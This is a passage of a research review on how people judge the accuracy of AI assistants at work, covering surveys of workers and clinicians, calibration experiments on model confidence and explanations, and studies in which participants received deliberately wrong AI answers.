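For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week for three real examples each, ideally one in which AI created something, one in which it found or processed information and one in which it gave advice. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in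 their ability to evaluate the output.

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%. Each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds of reporting critical thinking, which would reduce a 60% chance to about 43%. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of self-confidence, and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

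General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the model included confidence in the particular task. People therefore seem to decide task by task, which Lee and See call functional specificity. This is encouraging, because workers need to judge tasks separately to check the right ones. It also suggests that surveys with one general question about trust miss much of what guides people's behaviour.

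Lee and colleagues found that people report less scrutiny where they think AI is capable. The study didn't measure whether the output was correct, so the results don't show that confident workers check too little. A worker who is rightly confident in AI's grammar corrections and seldom checks them would contribute to the same negative relationship between confidence and checking as a worker who is wrongly confident in its legal letters. Checking less saves time without much harm only if workers are right about where AI is capable.

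Written answers suggest that a few participants believed AI always gave truthful, high-quality information, and that others accepted its output by default because they doubted their own ability. This second group was the least likely to notice an error, and their low self-confidence also made them less likely to look for one.

Many participants gave reasons for not thinking critically that had little to do with accuracy. Fifty-five said the task was trivial, 44 mentioned lack of time, and 58 said they had difficulty inspecting the output, for instance because they did not know the subject. A sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job said there was little room to think about the result. Someone in this position may know how often AI is wrong and still send its output unchecked. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a lack of checking that a worker believes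 the output is right.

The 59% also covers more than verification, because participants counted setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and adjusting the tone of an email as critical thinking. Only 114 of the 319 described comparing output with outside sources, and 23 described looking up the sources that the AI cited. Before answering, participants read examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code. These helped them understand the question but may also have suggested what a good answer would look like. Participants also chose which tasks to describe, so they may have picked memorable ones over routine ones.

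### Clinicians who check seven outputs in ten

A hospital survey came closer to measuring checking. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, to answer a questionnaire between January and March 2026. They analysed 126 replies, 56 of them from people who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. Most of these 56 relied on ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries.

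On average, regular users in the Romanian survey estimated that, before entering AI text in a patient's record, they had checked 70% of it line by line against the source information. Only this figure estimates *v*, the share of outputs checked, because the 75% in the Google survey counts people and the 59% in Lee and colleagues' study counts tasks. The Romanian survey also set a high standard for what counts as a check, so clinicians may have read the remaining 30% more quickly. The survey did not establish that any of it reached a patient's record unchanged.

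Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot show whether the 70% reflects selective review or complacency. Two doctors who both check 70% of their drafts could miss very different numbers of errors if one skips routine translations and the other skips discharge summaries at the end of a busy day. Asking for a separate percentage for each kind of document would have helped, though only a review of the drafts could show where the errors were.

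In the survey, 36 of the 56 regular users (64%) reported finding a clinically relevant error at some point. The questionnaire defined this as an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if left uncorrected. This is much better than asking about "mistakes" in general, because it specifies how serious the error has to be. But the error rate can't be calculated from the answers, because the survey did not record how many drafts each person had checked.

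The table shows the error rate that would give a 64% chance of finding at least one error if everyone had checked the same number of drafts and recognised every error in them.

| Drafts checked per person | Error rate that fits the survey |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The same survey result therefore fits error rates that differ by a factor of 50. If clinicians missed some errors, the true rates would be higher.

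Clinicians who had found an error said they checked 74% of outputs on average, compared with 64% among those who had not. Finding an error may have made them more careful, or they may have found errors because they were already checking more. The survey asked them only once, so it cannot show which came first.

People who trusted AI more tended to check it less. The correlation was −0.31 (confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06), where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Part of this relationship comes from how the researchers measured trust. One of the five items in their trust scale was whether AI output needs word-by-word checking before use, and another was whether the person would trust a discharge summary after a brief read-through. Believing in thorough checking therefore lowers a person's trust score. A scale with only the items about accuracy would better test whether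 people who think AI is more accurate check it less.

Regular users averaged 44 out of 100 on the trust scale, just below the midpoint, and 73% were concerned about factual errors, about the same as the 77% of other respondents. The Google survey also found no clear difference between users and non-users. Many clinicians apparently use AI because it saves time rather than because they think it is always right.

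Most regular users had found a serious error and kept using AI. This does not necessarily contradict the research on algorithm aversion because, as in the Australian Treasury's trial, anyone who gave up after an error would be missing from this group. The 23 occasional users may also have included people who had cut back for that reason.

### Memory, embarrassment and commercial polls

All these surveys rely on memory, and people remember some errors better than others. A clinician is likely to remember an invented drug dose for years but forget a missing follow-up date within a week. Asking whether an error has *ever* happened reduces this problem, because one memorable case is enough to answer yes, but it discards almost all the information about how often the error happened.

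People may also give answers that make them look responsible. Admitting to unchecked work is embarrassing, and for a doctor it could have professional consequences. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but still warn that employees may have under-reported careless use. For the same reason, the clinicians' 70% is more likely to be too high than too low. Comparisons between groups can still be useful if the groups exaggerate their checking by similar amounts, but they are misleading if one group is more embarrassed than another, for example because its employer has just run a training course on responsible AI.

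Surveys can reduce the effect of embarrassment by asking people about others' behaviour. In the 47-country survey, 47% of employees said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, but 63% said they had seen or heard of others doing so. Dishonest answers may explain some of the gap, but it would exist even if everyone were honest, because many colleagues can notice the same person's behaviour.

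The same arithmetic affects surveys of managers. HRD's *Workers’ AI errors proving costly to employers* reports a poll of 1,146 US managers in January 2026 by Resume.org, in which 70% had seen at least one AI-related error by someone they directly managed in the past year. If each manager had ten staff who made errors independently of one another, 70% of managers would see an error even if only about 11% of staff made one that their manager noticed. Reading the 70% as a share of workers would then overstate the share who made such errors about sixfold.

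Surveying people who receive AI-assisted work has a different advantage, because they see errors that the sender missed. Lockey and Gillespie cite a survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab in which 40% of US workers said they had received "workslop" from colleagues in the past month. The term means AI-generated content that looks good but has too little substance to be useful. Recipients spent almost two hours on average dealing with each case. However, they had to guess whether AI was responsible, and some may have blamed it for a colleague's own poor work.

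Companies that sell software or career services have published many similar polls. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a poll by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. In it, 35% of more than 1,000 employed US adults said they "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output before using it. Tech Newsday's *Workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing “AI workslop”* covers a poll for the automation company Zapier, in which 74% said low-quality AI output had caused problems at work. Workers who spent five or more hours a week correcting AI output were more than twice as likely as others to report lost revenue, clients or deals.

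These companies gain publicity from striking figures, but that does not make the answers false. The greater problem is that the figures combine different cases. Resume Now's 35% includes both people who hardly ever look at AI output and people who look at it now and then, perhaps when it matters. Zapier's heavy correctors could have reported more damage because they had worse output, more AI-assisted work or higher standards. The polls are reasonable evidence that damaging errors happen, but they are not a good measure of how often.

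### Comparing what people report with what AI does

None of these surveys asked people to estimate an error rate, so they cannot show whether people judge that rate correctly. A better questionnaire would take a recent, countable set of work, such as the last 20 AI drafts a person used, and ask how many they checked and in how many they found an error that mattered. Dividing the second number by the first would give each person's observed error rate. Stoiacovici and colleagues' questionnaire already defined an error precisely and measured checking, and needed only these counts. Independent reviewers could then examine the same drafts to count the errors the clinicians missed. The researchers recommend such a review for future studies.

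Self-reports are better suited to testing whether people correctly rank tasks by how well AI does them. Lee and colleagues' participants rated AI's ability on each task separately, so an expert could grade the output from the same tasks and check whether better output had higher ratings.

Surveys that repeat the same question can also show whether opinions change with accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues found that between late 2022 and late 2024, people in most of the 17 countries they had surveyed before came to see AI systems as less trustworthy and became less willing to rely on them. Developers' trust in AI's accuracy also fell, from 40% to 29% by 2025. AI models improved considerably over these years, so opinions worsened as accuracy increased.

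People may have judged what they saw accurately even as their trust fell. Many respondents in 2022 had little experience of generative AI and were judging an idea, while by 2024 many had seen its mistakes themselves. Developers also began to give AI larger tasks. Someone who used it to complete single lines of code in 2023 and to write whole features in 2025 could have seen more errors in 2025, even though the newer model would have made fewer on the earlier tasks. Their falling trust would then accurately reflect the errors they saw in their own work.

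## Experiments comparing confidence in AI answers with their accuracy

Unlike the surveys, controlled experiments can measure calibration and discrimination directly. Researchers show people an AI's answer to a question with a known solution, ask how likely the answer is to be right, and compare their estimates with the truth. However, the participants are usually members of the public judging quiz answers rather than workers judging drafts in their own field.

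### What people can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues ran two main experiments with 301 US adults, each of whom judged 40 answers. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Participants read each question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, with 122 participants, the models explained their answers in their normal style.

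The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". The calibration gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence match the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

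| Model | Calibration error, model's own confidence | Calibration error, participants | AUC, model's own confidence | AUC, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

An AUC of 0.59 is only slightly better than guessing. Suppose a person sorts 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, into 60 to trust and 40 to doubt, as Worker C did in the earlier example. With an AUC of 0.59, the doubtful pile would contain about 11 of the 20 wrong outputs, compared with 8 if the person sorted at random. Sorting by a model's confidence, with an AUC of 0.75, would put 16 there. The models' confidence was therefore useful for identifying doubtful answers, but people reading the explanations got very little of that information.

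The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions and small for trivia. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people tend to overestimate AI's accuracy, but their choice of questions explains part of this. To cover the full range of model confidence, they included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a large sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those that participants saw. Someone who knew its general accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on those questions by 22 percentage points. Question selection can't explain all of the overestimation, because PaLM 2 did about as well on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and participants misjudged its accuracy the most.

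Based on the published figures, participants' average confidence was at most about 80% for each model, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. Confidence of 80% would be far too high for a model that gets half its answers right, but too low for one that gets 95% right. The experiment therefore gives no reason to assume that people overestimate a much better assistant on easier work.

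### Longer explanations and more confident wording

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write explanations in nine styles, each combining one of three degrees of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with one of three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones a median of 24 to 34. The briefest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty.

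Participants' confidence rose with each step in the AI's wording from "not sure" to "sure", and also with the length of its explanations. Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage persuasive explanations. Developers often train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

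The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording reflected its own confidence. They kept only the judgments of answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, for example when GPT-3.5 wrote that it was "sure" and its confidence was above 75%. For GPT-3.5, the participants' calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and their AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. In the sorting example, that would raise the number of wrong outputs in the doubtful pile from 11 to 14. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, though, the AUC was still 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20.

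Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants judge its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. A worker who can look up the answer or ask a colleague has more to gain from a warning that the model is unsure.

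*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that most assistants don't express doubt about their answers unless someone prompts them to. It also reports that people tend to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is…", even more than on explicitly confident ones. People seem to take the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence.

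Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models in five languages to say how certain they were of their answers. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 38% of its confident English answers and 77% of its confident German ones. The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, then decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese.

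The paper calls the product of the two rates overreliance risk, the chance that a person relies on a confidently worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o it is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones. This had to be true in the experiment because nobody saw the answers, but a worker who reads the whole reply may reject some of the wrong ones. The two rates also come from different questions.

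GPT-4o used cautious wording in 59% of its Japanese answers. This may not protect Japanese users, because participants were more willing to rely on cautiously worded replies in Japanese than in English, where such phrases are less routine. An employer with staff in several countries can't assume that a translated "I think" will prompt the same amount of checking everywhere.

### Asking the AI how sure it is

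A worker can also ask the assistant how confident it is, as a percentage, but the usefulness of that figure depends on how well it matches accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they answered more questions correctly.

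To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given only the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also stated the chance that their guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year range, models stated an average chance of 34%, when the real chance was under 10%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, when the real chance was 92%. The models' stated confidence rose as the range widened, but by much less than the real probability did.

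Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people's confidence in their own answers. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions become harder or easier. Workers who adopt the assistant's stated confidence will overestimate its accuracy most on the hardest tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

In the lifespan test, stated confidence was much more accurate for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their average stated confidence was 53.5%, and their real chance of being right was 54.2%. For the other six models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. This is encouraging for newer assistants, but the lifespan question makes its difficulty obvious, since a guess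 within one year is clearly harder than a guess within 20, whereas a request to summarise a contract gives no comparable clue.

Stated confidence has been less useful on some professional questions. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GLM-4-32B gave 81% of its water engineering answers the top confidence score of 5. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gave 71% of its answers that score, and its average confidence was 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones. An engineer who checked only the answers scoring below 5 would miss many of the errors.

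Models also seem to be more confident in answers they take to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models' confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked them to rate it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the related conclusion in its title, using experiments in which models gave an answer first and their confidence in a separate step. A worker who asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation may therefore get an overconfident reply.

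Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which improved calibration in their tests. However, they asked the models about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so any method that lowers confidence in all answers would score well. With an assistant that is usually right, the same method could produce low confidence in too many correct answers.

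Even an assistant that reported its internal confidence faithfully would give some wrong answers with high confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts the typical AUC of models' confidence signals at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions, well above what participants achieved by reading explanations.

### Judging the next task by the last one

Workers often have to decide whether to use an assistant before they have an answer to inspect. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied how people expect an assistant to perform, using 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems and offered a bonus for accurate predictions.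 The average prediction was 80%.

Participants estimated ChatGPT's overall accuracy almost perfectly but misjudged which problems it would get wrong. They predicted a success rate of about 90% on the problems that people find easiest and about 65% on the hardest. ChatGPT's actual success rate had almost no relation to how hard people found a problem. Workers who made the same mistake would check AI answers too little on tasks that seem easy and too much on tasks that seem hard.

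Dreyfuss and Raux call this "human projection", the assumption that problems difficult for people are also difficult for AI. This assumption also affected what participants learned from a single example. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered participants' expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

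Another experiment tested whether people overcome this with practice. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants gave a problem to either an AI or a human and then learned whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants eventually chose that policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it every problem.

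Office assistants resemble the chatbot version. Their users also rarely learn the outcome of each task as quickly, so they may take longer to discover where an assistant is weak.

The type of error also affects whether people choose to use an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All of these answers were useless, but some were closer to the question than others. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, or roughly 6 and 15 people, so the evidence on later use is limited. Dewey's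 answers were mostly very useful overall, so the stranger mistakes discouraged some parents from choosing a tool that would probably have helped them.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered 79 types of task. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its response to another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to affect people's expectations, and collected 18,972 examples in all. People were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

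Some of the changes in people's confidence were reasonable but mistaken. After seeing a model correctly answer an economics question that required a calculation, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues show mathematically that such misjudgments can make a better model produce worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with all calculus. If so, it will make more errors than the first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic.

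The researchers tested this idea on eight models, using a program trained on the survey answers to predict people's expectations. When users were assumed to need only 50% confidence before relying on a model, GPT-4 matched those expectations best, scoring 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they were assumed to need 99%, GPT-4 did worst, at 0.379, but the difference was very small, since the weakest model scored only 0.392. The test also used predicted expectations, and all eight models are now old. The result is therefore better evidence that the problem can occur than of how much it matters with current assistants.

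Other research suggests that people form one general impression of an AI and judge it by human standards. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they are not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted GPT-4o's choices in decision problems, and their average predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

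### A 2026 experiment with different results

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested the role of difficulty with a more typical office task. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

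The average bid was 23 cents among people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen it fail on complex ones. Chance could explain the difference (p = 0.16). In a questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small effect.

The effect may be weaker because participants saw ten examples and a summary of the error rate, whereas those in Dreyfuss and Raux's prediction experiment saw a single example. People may rely on how hard a task is for humans mainly when they have little other information. Anthis and colleagues suggest that it also matters how easily users can recognise the pattern of errors. For example, if a tool always fails on simple diagrams, users can predict its errors even though the pattern is strange.

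The results also show how strongly people respond to an error rate. Someone who wanted only to maximise average winnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Bid implied by the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so effort, caution or doubts about their instructions could explain why they bid so little. The differences between the groups are more informative. The average bid was only 6 cents lower for the tool with a 50% success rate than for the one with a 90% success rate, when a gap of 20 cents would have matched the difference in success rates. Participants valued the better tool more, but they responded weakly to the size of the difference, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.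 If workers respond in the same way, a large improvement in an assistant could raise its rating only slightly.

### When answers disagree

In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues tested how people react when an AI contradicts itself. They gave participants one, two or three AI-written passages about the same question. Inconsistencies between the passages lowered participants' opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of the information. Understanding improved most among people who read two passages.

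Workers' ratings of an assistant can depend on how they check its answers, which complicates using ratings to measure error. Suppose two colleagues use the same assistant, and one asks every important question twice. That person will see more contradictions and may rate the assistant lower because they have better information about it. They may also pass on fewer errors.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied contradictions within a single answer's explanation in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations generally made people rely more on the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

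### From quiz questions to professional work

Most of these participants had little specialist knowledge of the questions, which makes errors harder to notice. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear advantage for people who rated their own knowledge of a subject higher. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get at least half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and both groups were about equally badly calibrated. This is weak evidence about professionals such as doctors and lawyers, because expecting to get half the questions right is very different from having professional expertise.

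Workers see many outputs of the same kind and sometimes find out which were wrong, which could make their judgments better than those of participants in these experiments. But they also receive long documents, which could make their judgments worse, because a few errors may be mixed in with many correct statements and length could affect confidence more. Steyvers and colleagues tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and say it is unclear whether their results apply to longer answers.

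Studies of professionals suggest that expertise does not prevent people from misjudging AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it. They also cite Agarwal and colleagues (2023), who found that high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. These findings concern the results of the work. Workers' estimates of how likely each AI answer is to be correct would be more direct evidence of calibration.

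Workers may also misjudge their own work when they use AI to produce it. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which people took a test with AI assistance and overestimated their scores, strong and weak performers by similar amounts. The AI alone scored higher than the people using it, partly because they sometimes overrode its correct advice. A worker could judge the assistant accurately and still be too confident in a report finished with its help.

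Researchers could test calibration at work by asking staff to estimate the probability that each draft is right before they check it. Rare errors make discrimination hard to measure this way. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a worker who rates 40 will see only about two wrong ones. Adding more wrong drafts would help, but it would make staff look overconfident if they expected the usual error rate. It would be better to collect the ratings during normal work, then have experts grade every draft that staff doubted and a random sample of the rest. By giving the sampled drafts more weight, researchers could estimate both calibration and discrimination without changing how often staff see an error.

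## Experiments in which people work with faulty AI output

Some experiments record whether people accept an AI's error, correct it, or replace it with a mistake of their own, which confidence ratings don't measure. Some of these experiments use errors the AI made itself, while others use errors that researchers planted so they would know exactly which outputs were wrong.

### Consultants with a task that defeated GPT-4

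*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., journal version 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants did tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up new shoes for a neglected market, and those with AI worked faster and better than those without it.

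The other 373 participants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The task was designed so that someone who simply gave GPT-4 the instructions and files would get the wrong brand. Interviews with company staff included details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything participants needed. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

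| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

These results give a minimum for how many consultants GPT-4 misled, but they don't show how many followed its advice. If 84% of each group would have been right without AI, at least 16% of the consultants who would have been right went wrong with GPT-4, and at least 29% went wrong with GPT-4 and prompt training.

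Graders who did not know the right answer scored how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7, compared with about 6 for right ones written without it. A manager who judged the recommendations by the quality of their arguments would therefore have tended to prefer the wrong ones. Newer models might well solve this case, but they also write fluently when they are wrong.

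### Following deliberately wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an obvious but wrong answer. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

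In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Those two figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it.

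The 80% overstates how often the chatbot made people miss puzzles they would have solved alone, since many would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than among people working alone, but participants consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, then about 27% of the wrong answers it gave led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. That figure is closer to the strict laboratory definition of overreliance, which counts only switches from right to wrong. The 80% also matters to an employer, because an error gets through whether or not the worker would have made it alone.

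The chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its advice was wrong. Some of the increase was justified, because average accuracy rose from 46% to about 51%. Confidence was not clearly lower among people whose chatbot was wrong more often (p = .20). Without feedback, most participants seem not to have noticed how unreliable the chatbot was.

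### Doctors with flawed advice

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, published in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but detectable by trained doctors.

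Doctors given unmodified advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given flawed advice on three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 percentage points (confidence interval 10 to 27). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the unadjusted gap implies that accuracy was about 29 points lower with flawed advice on the other three. These figures include doctors who never looked at the advice. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

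These scores measure the doctors' final diagnoses, not the share of wrong recommendations they accepted. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that flawed advice was worse than unmodified advice, but not whether doctors would have done better with no advice.

### Why planted errors can mislead in both directions

Half of the advice was wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments, as it was for the doctors who received flawed recommendations. Few people would keep using an AI assistant that was wrong that often, so the overreliance measured in these experiments could be higher or lower than it is at work.

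The figure could be too high because it is often sensible to follow an assistant that is usually right. Suppose a worker is 60% sure of an answer and the assistant gives a different one. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the worker's, its answer is nearly 13 times as likely to be right as the worker's. If it is right only half the time, the worker's answer is 1.5 times as likely to be right. Participants who judged Shaw and Nave's chatbot by their everyday experience of ChatGPT had no reason to expect half its answers to be wrong. The planted errors were also the ones people find most tempting, and many real errors are easier to spot.

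The figures could instead be too low because frequent errors make people more careful. A doctor who notices one absurd recommendation may examine the next five more closely. Errors are rarer at work, so people may be less alert there, and the prevalence effect suggests they would miss a larger share. But frequent errors can alert people only if they notice some of them, so this bias is more likely to affect the doctors, who had the knowledge to recognise the errors, than Shaw and Nave's participants, who rejected only a fifth of the wrong answers.

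The number of errors that get through also depends on how many the AI makes. The table starts from Shaw and Nave's first experiment and adds three hypothetical workplaces in which 5% of the AI's answers are wrong.

| Per 100 answers consulted | Wrong answers | Share accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Workplace, same acceptance | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Workplace, less alert staff | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
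| Workplace, errors easier to spot | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

Far fewer errors get through in all three workplaces than in the experiment, even in the workplace where staff are less alert. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore exaggerate the total damage while understating how readily people accept each error.

If participants used the chatbot in the same way whatever its error rate, they would have solved more puzzles with it than without it as long as it was wrong less than about 64% of the time, a much higher error rate than most assistants have. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", but accept that it can be rational when the AI is better than the person.

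None of these experiments compared frequent planted errors with rare ones. Researchers could do so by giving different groups the same wrong outputs mixed with different numbers of right ones, then comparing how often each group accepted the wrong ones. Studying rare errors would require many more decisions, because collecting 100 decisions about wrong outputs takes 200 decisions in total at an error rate of 50%, but 5,000 at 2%. Experiments with the AI's own errors provide a partial check. GPT-4's own errors misled consultants, although the researchers had chosen a task that it would get wrong.

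### Judging work done with AI

The AI's errors also arose naturally in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), the research on people's test scores that PsyPost reported. In the study, 246 US participants attempted 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to use ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5, more than even the best participants achieved.

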